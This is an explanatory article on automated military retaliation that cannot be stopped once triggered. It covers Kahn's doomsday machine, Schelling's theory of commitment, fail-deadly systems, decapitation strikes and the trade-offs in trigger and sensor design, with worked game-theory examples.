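# Automated military retaliation that cannot be stopped once triggered

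## What makes an automated military action impossible to stop

Automated military retaliation is an armed response that a machine or a preset procedure carries out after an attack without waiting for a new human order. The principle is older than computers. A sea mine explodes when a ship comes near, without anyone choosing that ship at that moment. Some modern air-defence systems can fire on incoming missiles by themselves, using radar and software instead of a simple fuse. The policy researcher Shaoyuan Wu points out in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters* (2026) that Cold War nuclear planners also relied on standing orders and automatic procedures, which had to work with only minutes available and communications failing.

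All of these are forms of delegated execution, in which people set the conditions and a machine or standing procedure carries out the action once they hold. The condition that starts the action is the trigger. Every such action has a point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent its effect. Depending on the system, that moment may come a second before the explosion or years earlier. Engineering limits often make it early, but a designer may also want it early because an enemy may find a threat easier to believe when nobody can withdraw it.

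### From the rule to the explosion

Suppose a government fears a surprise attack on its main airbase. Ministers and officers write a rule that a missile battery will fire on the attacker's fuel depots if blast sensors at the base register large explosions and radar has tracked incoming missiles in the previous ten minutes. A crew then arms the system by connecting the sensors to the launchers. The trigger occurs when both conditions are met, perhaps years later, and the computer releases the missiles. The effect is the destruction at the depots when the missiles arrive minutes later.

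The point of no return depends on the equipment. If each missile carries a radio receiver and a destruct charge, officers can abort the strike until shortly before impact. Without the receiver, their last chance to stop it ends at release. If release follows the trigger by only half a second, no officer can react in between, so that chance effectively ends at the trigger. If the attack cuts the cable between headquarters and the battery, the chance ends when the cable is cut. A battery with no off switch passes the point of no return when the crew arms it, so people give up the power to stop the response before they know whether there will ever be an attack.

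Some existing weapons are launched before the event that triggers their attack. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, lists one of these as fully autonomous: the Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area in search of enemy radars. Its trigger is a radar signal, which may never come. Such weapons match sensor readings against a generalised "target profile", a term used in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) concludes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

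Military writers usually describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task until a person approves the next one. With a human on the loop, it continues unless a person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise and correct it while it runs. Scharre treats the time between the start of a failure and the first possible correction as a key element of the risk. By that measure, the labels can mislead, because a person may be "on the loop" of a system that finishes its work before they can intervene.

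### Six causes of irreversibility

Physics is the plainest cause. A shell that has left the barrel has no engine to shut off and usually no way to receive an order. The warhead of a long-range missile is in a similar position once the engines burn out. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) argues for adding an abort mechanism to such missiles, but concedes that plasma around the warhead blocks radio as it re-enters the atmosphere. Even a warhead with a receiver could not receive commands for most of its last minute.

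An automated action can happen too fast for a person to stop it, even when the abort mechanism works. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where offering the wheel to an inattentive passenger gives him only "the illusion of control". Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, applied the point to weapons in Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), warning that by the time a decision reaches the human operator it is probably too late. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that when a machine completes an action before its supervisor can intervene, the commander is responsible for the consequences of a decision they never made.

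An automated attack also cannot be stopped if the abort order does not reach the weapon. An enemy can jam the radio link, an explosion can cut it, or the designers may have left it out so that there is nothing to jam. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a report of "fire, forget and find" weapons, which were programmed so that they could attack without a data connection to the operator.

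Sometimes an automated action cannot be stopped because the military chose not to include a way to abort it. Test missiles commonly carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by remote control if the missile flew off course. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's land-based missiles and bombers, refused to put the same device on its operational missiles in case the Soviets found a way to detonate them all in flight. Allen and Levin take this account from the journalist Eric Schlosser. The decision protected a retaliatory strike from this kind of sabotage, but it also meant that missiles launched by mistake could not be destroyed by remote control.

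An operator may also have an override, the power to cancel or change what the system is about to do, and not use it. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery had an override but let the system engage an allied aircraft. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. But more time helps only if the operator doubts the system, and someone who has seen it be right a thousand times has little reason to.

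The last cause is the enemy's reply, which lies outside the system and may make stopping the action pointless. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) considered a signal that would quietly disarm a mislaunched warhead in flight. He thought it the cheapest and technically simplest method, but inadequate on its own. The targeted country would still see an incoming missile on its radar and might launch its own weapons in response, starting a war even though the abort had worked. Frankel therefore wanted the destruction to be visible to the other side, if necessary through a very small nuclear explosion in space whose X-rays foreign satellites could detect.

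These causes call for different repairs, but it can be hard to establish after an accident which one was at work. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* concluded that the missile does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, which left no way to abort. Analysts and officers in The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile* assumed that it did have one, and wondered why nobody had activated the self-destruct or reprogramming option. India needs to add a device if the missile has none, but otherwise it needs to find out why people with a working device did not use it for nearly seven minutes.

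### Irreversible execution and irreversible damage

The same accident shows the difference between an action that cannot be stopped and damage that cannot be repaired, both of which are called "irreversible". Nobody stopped the BrahMos missile, which flew for 406 seconds, 224 of them over Pakistan, before hitting a wall, according to Pakistani air force figures published in The Wire. But the damage was repairable, and the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* notes that the missile struck no military target and killed no civilians. The outcome could have been far worse if Pakistan's general staff had taken the missile for an attack.

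An operator can also have a working off switch but learn that he needs it only after the weapon has hit its first wrong target. Scharre writes that a person in or on the loop will not necessarily prevent a failure, but can keep it from continuing. How much harm he prevents depends on what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it. Damage potential grows with the delay before correction, the weapon's rate of fire, its ammunition supply and its range. In the extreme case, a malfunctioning weapon keeps attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type may fail with it because they run the same software.

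A designer who cannot make automated retaliation stoppable once it has begun can still limit the damage by giving the system fewer or less destructive missiles, but this weakens the threat.

### Deciding and executing

Wu stresses that political authorities, rather than the machine, decide to retaliate, and that they do so beforehand, when they define thresholds and rules. Execution follows when the conditions hold. People may therefore have chosen every detail of a response and still be unable to stop it. Wu describes a range of systems, starting with those in which leaders keep a continuous veto during a crisis. Mixed designs hand over execution only after an event such as a catastrophic loss of communications. At the far end of the range, the system proceeds whatever the leaders do or say.

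DiNapoli (2026) reports in *The End of the Loop* that the White House forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This policy keeps a person in the chain up to the launch, but it provides no way to stop a missile already in flight.

Wu thinks little would be lost by removing the person at the end of the chain, because people under extreme pressure mostly follow protocols that others wrote earlier, and the human check is largely a reassuring symbol. Wu acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. The case of Stanislav Petrov counts against it. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a satellite warning of an American missile attack to be false; the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flares. One good judgement does not prove that officers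 can usually be trusted to make it. But while a government can decide years ahead how it will respond to an attack, no rule written in advance could have settled whether the signal Petrov saw was one.

### False triggers and missed attacks

A delegated system can make two kinds of error about that signal. It can start the action when the event it was meant to answer has not happened, which is a false trigger, or fail to start it when the event has happened, which is a missed attack.

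With a given set of sensors, reducing false triggers tends to increase missed attacks, and vice versa. For example, a sensor might wrongly report an attack in 1 per cent of alarming but harmless situations and miss 10 per cent of real attacks (the figures are invented). If the designer adds a second, independent sensor of the same quality and requires both to agree, the false-trigger rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, but the chance of missing a real attack rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If either sensor can trigger the system alone, missed attacks fall to 1 per cent and false triggers rise to about 2 per cent. Better sensors or more time to look can reduce both errors, but once those improvements are used up, the designer has to choose which error to reduce.

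Specialists in nuclear command call this the always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always work when the leadership orders it and never otherwise. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, observes that safeguards against unauthorised launch also make weapons more likely to be destroyed or disabled in a crisis. Training matters as well as hardware. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that drilling crews for a surprise attack may bias them towards "always" and so raise the risk of an unnecessary nuclear war. A human president can at least wait, and a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) would let the president order a delayed response, to avoid choosing between ignoring a real attack and answering a false one. An automatic system can wait only if someone built in the delay.

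### What happens when the line goes dead

Silence is hard to interpret because a broken cable and a destroyed capital can both cause it. A fail-safe system takes no action when communication or control is lost. Circuit breakers on stock exchanges offer a civilian model. According to Defense One (2015), regulators imposed them after the 2010 "flash crash" to halt trading when prices plunge. Oktenli proposes something similar for weapons. Before a grave action, the system would wait for a fixed period and abort if it received no authorisation in that time.

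A fail-deadly design defaults to attack. States might build one because an enemy who knows a retaliatory force is fail-safe can try to disable it by cutting its communications or killing the people who give the orders. The Soviet Perimeter system, intended to get launch orders out after such a strike, is the best-known step in this direction. The drawback is that any fault that imitates the loss of command pushes towards war, so a fail-deadly design accepts more false triggers than a fail-safe one in exchange for fewer missed attacks.

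Irreversibility makes these choices more consequential because the designer cannot correct a badly drawn trigger after it fires. Wu expects designers to respond with narrow, explicit and conservative conditions. That is reasonable, though the fear of missing an attack favors broader ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "rigidity and mistaken commitments" among the dangers of AI systems that deal with one another, and suggests research on keeping humans in the loop and on limiting the power to make commitments at all. One question is therefore how much accuracy or deterrent force a designer should give up when nobody can take the action back.

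An adversary facing a response that people control can hope to frighten them, bargain with them or kill them before they act. If nobody can stop the response, he has to make his choice before the trigger, with the punishment already fixed. He may hold back, or he may attack because he judges that he can bear the punishment.

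## The doomsday machine and the case for a threat nobody can call off

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined the most extreme punishment of this kind in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, Kahn supposed, the United States could build a device whose only function was to kill everyone on Earth. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet down and connect it to a computer that received data from hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device without a human order, and nobody could stop it.

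Kahn did not want anyone to build the doomsday machine. According to the magazine's introduction, most people at the time expected a nuclear war to be instant, automatic and total, and Kahn invented the machine to show how absurd that expectation was. But the machine addresses a real problem, because a country that has just been attacked may have little to gain by hitting back.

### Why a victim might not retaliate

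Suppose one government is deciding whether to launch a surprise attack on another. If it attacks, the victim decides whether to retaliate. The figures below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to each side.

| Outcome | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −50 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −55 |

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting with the last decision. Once the bombs have fallen, the victim has lost 50 whatever it does. Retaliation would bring nobody back, and the victim would lose another 5 when the attacker's remaining weapons hit. So the victim does nothing. The attacker can work this out beforehand, so it expects to gain 10 and attacks.

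Now suppose a machine carries out the retaliation and the victim's leaders cannot stop it. The attacker loses 100 if it attacks and nothing if it holds back, so it holds back. The victim ends up with 0 instead of −50 because it gave up the option of not retaliating, which it would have chosen after an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described the purpose of such threats as deterring an attack, not avenging it.

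Real victims do not always calculate like this, and some threats are believable without a machine. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling writes that nobody thought Churchill had redone his calculations before promising to fight on the beaches. Threats on behalf of other countries are harder to believe. Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France.

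### Kahn's six tests

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to a paper from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded. His machine is as frightening as a deterrent can be. It is inexorable because an enemy can neither destroy it nor frighten its operators, and persuasive because anyone can understand the rule that sets it off. It is also cheap. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague, recalls in an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kahn thought it could be built within ten years at relatively low cost. The $10 billion was a fifth of annual US defence spending by the mid-1960s, according to Schelling's figure.

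The risk of accidents is harder to judge. Kahn called coding errors an important technical consideration, but in a fuller version of the passage, on Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* page, he also counts a low probability of accidents or miscalculations among the machine's strengths. An enemy who knows exactly what will trigger the machine is less likely to start a war by mistake, and a rule that requires five explosions would ignore a single bomb that went off accidentally. But neither of these would protect against a fault in the program.

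The machine fails the test of control. Kahn accepted that it gave deterrence the best chance of working but still found it "totally unsatisfactory", because a strategist must also consider what happens if deterrence fails. The machine would then kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Putting a person in charge of it did not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world.

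Suppose that in this game the end of the world counts as −1,000 for the victim, and that without a deterrent there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack over some period. An attack means a loss of 50 for the victim, so the expected loss is 5. A machine that deters every attack but has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false trigger over the same period has the same expected loss, so it must be more reliable than that to be worth having. If a false trigger meant a loss of only 55, as it might with a limited strike that the other side answers, the victim could tolerate an error rate of about 9 per cent. Threatening to end the world adds no deterrence against an attacker whom the loss of 100 already deters.

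Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy a doomsday machine. He worried more about what he called the Homicide Pact, in which each side automatically destroys the other if deterrence fails. It had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form, but practical men found it easier to accept because they would be killed by the enemy's weapons rather than by their own.

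### Leaving the last chance to the other side

Schelling saw that people give up control on purpose in much more ordinary disputes. In one of his examples, union leaders may stir up their members to expect $2 an hour so that the employer can see the leaders would lose their jobs if they settled for less. This is a commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own later choices so that others expect a given response. It makes a threat more credible, meaning that its target thinks the threatener is more likely to carry it out.

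An army can do the same by burning the bridge behind it. The advancing enemy then has to decide whether to fight an opponent who cannot retreat. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which assigns responsibility for a collision to the party that could still have avoided it when the other no longer could. He argues that in strategy, the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent often has the advantage. The 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it nearly impossible for the United States to stay out of a war. That left the Soviet Union to decide whether to start one.

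Schelling also gives two examples of delegated execution that needed no machine. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume that any order to stop was false. A Swiss order of April 1940, which every soldier carried in his service book, declared that the country would fight and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Both orders left no way to call off the resistance, because soldiers were told to disbelieve any attempt to do so. Schelling thought the orders were meant mainly for discipline and morale but might also help deter an attack, and he warned that such arrangements can be quite dangerous.

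They still leave more room for judgement than Kahn's machine does, because a Norwegian officer who found no invaders at the border could decide not to shoot.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

A government can also threaten a disaster that may or may not happen. Schelling argues that such a threat can work if the outcome does not depend entirely on the threatener's choice, even though someone who says that he may retaliate admits that he may not. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion will not believe him. He is more convincing if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over.

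Schelling's purest example is a small black box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner sets it going in front of the Russians and shows them that each day it has a known probability of starting a total war. It will keep running until they meet his demands, and he cannot stop it sooner. Schelling adds in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the enemy has less reason to hold out hoping that its owner will lose his nerve.

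The risk has to be small, because the box endangers its owner too and the enemy needs time to comply. If the risk is 1 per cent a week, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. An excessive threat from the box can destroy both sides before the enemy has had time to give in, whereas one from an ordinary deterrent, which does nothing until the enemy acts, is merely unnecessary.

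Threatening a modest risk of war is also safer if the enemy cannot back down, because he has lost control of his forces or his attack has gone too far to stop. A government that had threatened certain war would then have to fight or lose its credibility, while one that had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war would probably avoid it. A risk well short of certainty can still deter. In the retaliation game above, any chance greater than one in eleven is enough.

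Such threats can arise without anyone planning them. Schelling suggests that forces on high alert during a crisis already create one, since both sides know that a false alarm could start a war. But the danger influences the enemy only if it grows when he presses forward and shrinks when he stops, so an automatic system does not deter merely by being unreliable. A software fault that could launch the missiles regardless of what he does gives him no reason to hold back, though it may give him a reason to strike first.

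### What a commitment needs

A commitment works only if it comes before the other side decides. The other side must also see and believe it, and must not have made an opposite commitment.

Schelling illustrates why timing matters with an imaginary society in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as binding. Two people haggling over a house would each try to be first with a firm offer, because the other could then only accept or refuse it. If they had to bargain by letter, both might commit to incompatible offers before either letter arrived, and there would be no sale. Similarly, a government that switches on automated retaliation after the enemy has launched its missiles has committed itself too late to deter the attack.

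In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed Kahn's machine, the Soviet leader installs the device before telling anyone, and a single bomb from a rogue American bomber sets it off. Warnings can also fail when governments send them. In 1950 China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. Schelling writes that the Americans missed the message, misunderstood it or did not believe it, and pushed on with their forces badly exposed.

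A commitment may fail to deter an attacker even when he can observe it almost perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears when there is even slight noise in what the second player observes. Suppose that installing a retaliation machine costs the victim 1, and that the attacker's spies correctly report whether it exists 99 times out of 100. If the attacker is sure that the victim has installed it, he treats any report to the contrary as a mistake and holds back. But then the victim could save its money by not installing the machine, so the attacker has no reason to be sure. If he is sure that there is no machine, he dismisses any report of one and attacks, so the victim has no reason to pay for something that only makes the attack worse. The only stable result is that the victim installs no machine and the attacker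 attacks.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on each side following a single definite plan. If both sides may also choose at random, the same example has a stable outcome in which the victim installs the machine about 91 per cent of the time. The attacker holds back whenever his spies report a machine and attacks about 2 per cent of the time when they report none, so the victim keeps nearly all the benefit of commitment. The bad outcome remains possible, and the mathematics does not determine which one real governments would reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a similar game in the laboratory and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

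Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, identified a related weakness. In many standard games, if looking at the first player's move has even a small cost, the results are the same as if the second player could not look. A player who is sure what he will find doesn't look, and a commitment is pointless if nobody looks. Governments that rely on a commitment therefore have good reason to display it, which makes the secrecy around the Soviet Perimeter system hard to explain as deterrence.

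A government can display an automatic system without proving that it works. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling suspected that Khrushchev might not yet have had any missiles to fire at Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that software makes checking harder, because a government will not share its code for fear of revealing a weakness. Their survey suggests that automation makes threats somewhat more effective, and they add that if it does, governments have an incentive to claim systems they do not have. Public statements and intelligence reports can make such a claim more plausible, but neither shows that the leaders have no hidden off switch.

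### Two committed sides

Kahn imagined a doomsday machine with more information, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the machine would destroy the world if the Soviets violated it. But Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to have a machine.

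The game of chicken has the same structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose that if only one swerves, he loses 10 and the other gains 10. If both swerve, both score 0, and if they crash, each loses 100. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash, although the move would have won against a driver who could still swerve.

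When neither driver can see what the other is doing, deciding whether to throw out the wheel is itself a game of chicken. With these figures, in one equilibrium each driver throws out the wheel one time in ten, and they crash once in a hundred games. A driver who has kept his wheel can still correct a mistake about the other's intentions. Two governments with unstoppable systems and incompatible triggers would have to notice the conflict before either armed its system.

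### Committing to a signal instead of a war

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, ask whether a government could gain from commitment while still choosing whether to fight. In their model, a defender holds something a challenger wants. The defender would fight for it if its resolve is high and give it up if its resolve is low, and only the defender knows its own resolve. Some challengers want the prize so much that they will attack even if certain of a fight.

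The defender can try to show resolve by "burning money", for example on exercises or a higher state of alert. During the Cuban missile crisis the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, noted that the Soviets would see any change in the alert and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. The defender can instead "burn bridges" by creating a penalty that it suffers only if it backs down, such as the humiliation of breaking a public promise. Retaliation that nobody can stop is the extreme case, since it makes backing down impossible.

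Sawada and colleagues add a different commitment. Before the government knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a law or an algorithm that fixes which costly signal it will send at each level of resolve. The algorithm might issue warnings that trigger costly measures, or fire ammunition where it would hurt nobody. Leaders remain free to fight or give way if the challenger attacks.

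Without such a rule, a resolute defender has to spend enough that an irresolute one would not copy it. This amount is the value of the prize to the irresolute defender multiplied by the chance that a challenger who is certain of a fight will stay away. In one of the paper's examples, it is 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53. With the rule, an irresolute defender cannot bluff, so the two signals need only be different, and the smallest available expense, 0.1, is enough. If the defender is more likely than not to be resolute, it is cheaper still to reverse the signals, so that only an irresolute defender spends the money.

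The paper proves, under certain assumptions about payoffs and available signals, that this rule always leaves the defender better off than burning money alone. Burning bridges is better than the rule if the defender can make the penalty for backing down large enough, and worse if it cannot. The rule leaves the probability of war the same as under ordinary money-burning. Burning bridges never makes war less likely than burning money does, and can make it more likely, because a defender who would have given way may have to fight a challenger whom no threat could have deterred. Kahn objected to his machine because of a more extreme version of this problem.

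The results therefore favor automating some signals but offer little support for automating retaliation. They also assume that the challenger sees the rule clearly and that the defender cannot tamper with it. Sawada and colleagues leave cases where a government can change the plan or intervene in the algorithm for later research. An irresolute government would be tempted to do so, especially under the reversed signals, when its own law would require it to spend money telling the enemy that it will not fight.

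## The attacker's choice when retaliation is certain and its cost is fixed

A law that fixes a government's warnings in advance still leaves the decision to fight with its leaders. An enemy may try to kill them before they can order retaliation, which is called a decapitation strike. South Korea has planned for such a strike against North Korea. In 2022, the Carnegie Endowment described the strategy and a reported special unit for killing the North Korean leadership. It judged the strategy credible because South Korea has plenty of precision missiles.

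In *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, Wu argues that delegated execution would make decapitation strikes pointless. The essay is a self-published working paper, issued in January 2026 by EPINOVA LLC, the company Wu belongs to. Wu calls the argument structural rather than empirical, so it depends on reasoning, not data. Wu claims that an attacker who cannot reduce retaliation by striking first can only accept or reject a known loss. Wu also claims that designers will set narrow, high triggers because they know how hard the response will be to interrupt.

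### Why striking first could pay

A pre-emptive strike is an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack. According to Wu, it makes sense only if it reduces the probability, scale or certainty of retaliation; otherwise it changes only which side is hit first.

War plans include many targets besides leaders, and Wu argues that each matters through its effect on the people who decide. An attacker bombs airfields and missile sites partly to persuade the survivors that hitting back is futile, cuts off electricity so that a suffering public will press its government to give in, and destroys communications so that orders cannot get through. Damage to railways and ports works too slowly to affect the first response. Killing the leaders is central to the plan because states deliberately reserve the power to order retaliation for a few people. If those few are dead, the forces may not retaliate because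 they are still waiting for an order.

If the response needs no order, most of this plan fails. Public suffering cannot change a procedure that ministers approved years earlier, and cutting the cables does not stop a system that can work without them. Wu calls this "decapitation irrelevance". The term still applies if the leaders' deaths have some effect on the response, as long as that effect is too small for an attacker to rely on.

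The argument is weakest for attacks on the weapons themselves. A missile destroyed in its silo cannot be launched, whether a president or a computer gives the order. An attacker can therefore still reduce the scale of the retaliation, which Wu lists among the things a first strike might achieve.

### Accept or reject

A simple model separates these effects. Let B be the attacker's gain from a strike, p the probability of retaliation as he sees it, and C what retaliation would cost him. Let S be the loss he expects if he does not strike, perhaps because he thinks the enemy is about to attack him or will soon be much stronger. He strikes if

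B − pC > −S.

C is the size of the retaliatory punishment, which stays the same whatever the attacker says or does after crossing the trigger. In the table, B is 40 and C is 100. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Situation | p | S | Result of striking | Result of holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's leaders would survive to order retaliation | 0.80 | 0 | −40 | 0 | Holds back |
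| A decapitation strike would kill them | 0.30 | 0 | +10 | 0 | Strikes |
| Retaliation is automatic | 0.95 | 0 | −55 | 0 | Holds back |
| Retaliation is automatic, but waiting looks dangerous | 0.95 | 70 | −55 | −70 | Strikes |

The first three rows support Wu. A decapitation strike makes the attack worthwhile, and automation reverses that. The attacker breaks even when p equals (B + S)/C, which is 0.4 in these rows. An attacker who cannot reach the leaders is already deterred when p is 0.8, so raising it to 0.95 doesn't change his decision, and automation makes a difference only against an attacker who can reach them.

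In the last row, the break-even probability is 1.1, which is above the maximum of 1, so the punishment is too small to deter the attacker even if retaliation is certain. He would lose 60 by striking and 70 by waiting. At p = 0.95, the defender would need a punishment of about 116 to deter him.

The attacker may also be able to reduce C. If his first strike destroyed three-fifths of the defender's missiles and so reduced C to 40, he would expect to lose only 38 to automatic retaliation and would come out 2 ahead with S at zero. Automation protects the order to fire but not the missiles, which still need concrete, concealment or numbers to survive a first strike.

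Wu describes the attacker's cost as deterministic, which corresponds to a retaliation probability of p = 1. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, accepts that automation does not eliminate human choice, so p would be below 1 in real systems. An attacker who suspects a hidden off switch will estimate a lower p than the designer does.

Iran had delegated retaliation to people instead of machines. The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* (2026) describes how Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, split the military command into 31 cells that could carry on alone if an enemy destroyed the others. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the Guards' commander. Iranian forces still launched drones and missiles across the Middle East for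 days. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that units were following general instructions they had received in advance. Majid Yeganeh's *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026) notes that the political system did not collapse.

Killing the leaders did not prevent retaliation, which fits Wu's argument, but the prospect of retaliation had not deterred the attack. The attackers may have judged that they could withstand the retaliation, or they may have underestimated it. The National reports that the scale of the response surprised many, and Araghchi explained the plan only on the second day of the war, too late to deter the first strike. The case also fits Wu's theory imperfectly, because Iran's local commanders could use their judgement in a way that a machine could not.

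### What the attacker fears if he waits

Wu's main case is the pre-emptive strike, where S is large almost by definition because the attacker expects to be attacked at any moment. A government in that position compares retaliation with the attack it thinks is coming, rather than with peace.

S can also be large when the danger is years away. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what rivals might do if they believed that the United States would soon have AI systems powerful enough to let it dominate them. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will confer such an advantage. Still, a government that feared for its country's survival might attack to prevent this domination and accept the risk of nuclear war. In their model, the rival loses c in a preventive war and V<sub>B</sub> if the United States later dominates it, with V<sub>B</sub> greater than c. A rival that is sure it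 will otherwise be dominated therefore fights, although it expects to lose c by doing so.

Automation may itself raise or lower S. A government that is confident it could still retaliate after an attack has less reason to fire early on a doubtful warning, so its enemy has less reason to fear a panicky attack. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, mentions another possible benefit. If neither side controls the source of the danger, a crisis may be less of a test of wills, and a leader may lose less face by stepping back.

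But a threat must also convince its target that complying will keep him safe. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns that delegating decisions to a machine may destroy this reassurance if nobody can easily reverse them, or even if it is uncertain whether anyone can.

The model can include this problem. Let q be the probability that the machine hits the attacker even though he holds back. His expected loss from waiting is then S + qC, and he strikes if

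B + S > (p − q)C.

Suppose S is 30, with B, C and p as in the third row of the table. If the attacker believes the machine never makes a mistake, striking is worth 70 to him and holding back is worth 95, so he holds back. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will hit him even if he doesn't strike, holding back is worth only 65, so he strikes.

### How high to set the trigger

Wu expects few false triggers because cautious designers will not let the system respond to ambiguous signals, marginal incidents or provocations that the other side could still reverse. Wu thinks people who worry that automation will lower the threshold for war confuse how fast a response is with how likely it is to start.

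Suppose a designer requires three independent sensors to report an attack. Each, like the sensors in the earlier example, gives a false report in 1 per cent of alarming but harmless situations and detects 90 per cent of real attacks. The chance that all three give a false report in the same harmless situation is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance that all three detect a real attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

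The system would therefore miss more than a quarter of real attacks, and an attacker who knew this would put p no higher than 0.73. A probability of 0.73 would still deter the attacker in the third row of the table, but not one whose B and S add up to 80, whom a probability of 0.95 would have deterred. Wu's two claims are in tension here, because the first relies on near-certain retaliation and the second on a trigger that makes retaliation less certain.

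A voting rule eases the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false triggers. If any two of the three signals are enough to trigger retaliation, the system detects about 97 per cent of real attacks and triggers falsely in about 3 harmless situations out of 10,000. False triggers are still rare, but roughly 300 times as frequent as when all three signals must agree.

All these results assume that the signals fail independently, but three sensors may share a power supply, a software library or an incorrect definition of an attack. Suppose a shared fault makes all of them report an attack in one harmless situation out of a thousand. The false-trigger rate under the strictest rule then rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth sensor with the same fault would not reduce it. The designer would need a sensor that works differently and would have to find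 the shared fault before it caused a false trigger, but testing sensors one at a time may not reveal such faults.

If the system encounters ten alarming but harmless situations a year, and each has a one in a thousand chance of triggering it, the yearly risk of a false trigger is about 1 per cent. Over 50 years, the risk of at least one false trigger is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 per cent. With truly independent sensors, the 50-year risk would have been about 0.05 per cent. If two rival countries each ran a system with a 1 per cent yearly risk, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one system would fire by mistake within 50 years would be about 63 per cent.

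The better the system deters attacks, the larger the share of its firings that are mistakes. Suppose it deters so well that a real attack comes only once in a thousand years on average. If it detects 73 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent risk of a false trigger each year, about 93 per cent of its firings would be mistakes. A person who could still abort the response would be right to doubt that the attack was real, even though the designer had required three signals.

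Designers may choose low triggers. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), an AFP story, says that North Korea has revised its law to require an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if hostile forces threaten or disable its nuclear command. A threat to a command system is a broad condition that might cover a cyber intrusion, a conventional raid on a bunker or a missile that lands nearby by accident. According to the story, the attacks on Iran's leaders prompted the change. A government that fears its leaders will be killed has good reason to want a low trigger, because they may not survive long enough to confirm that a high one has been met.

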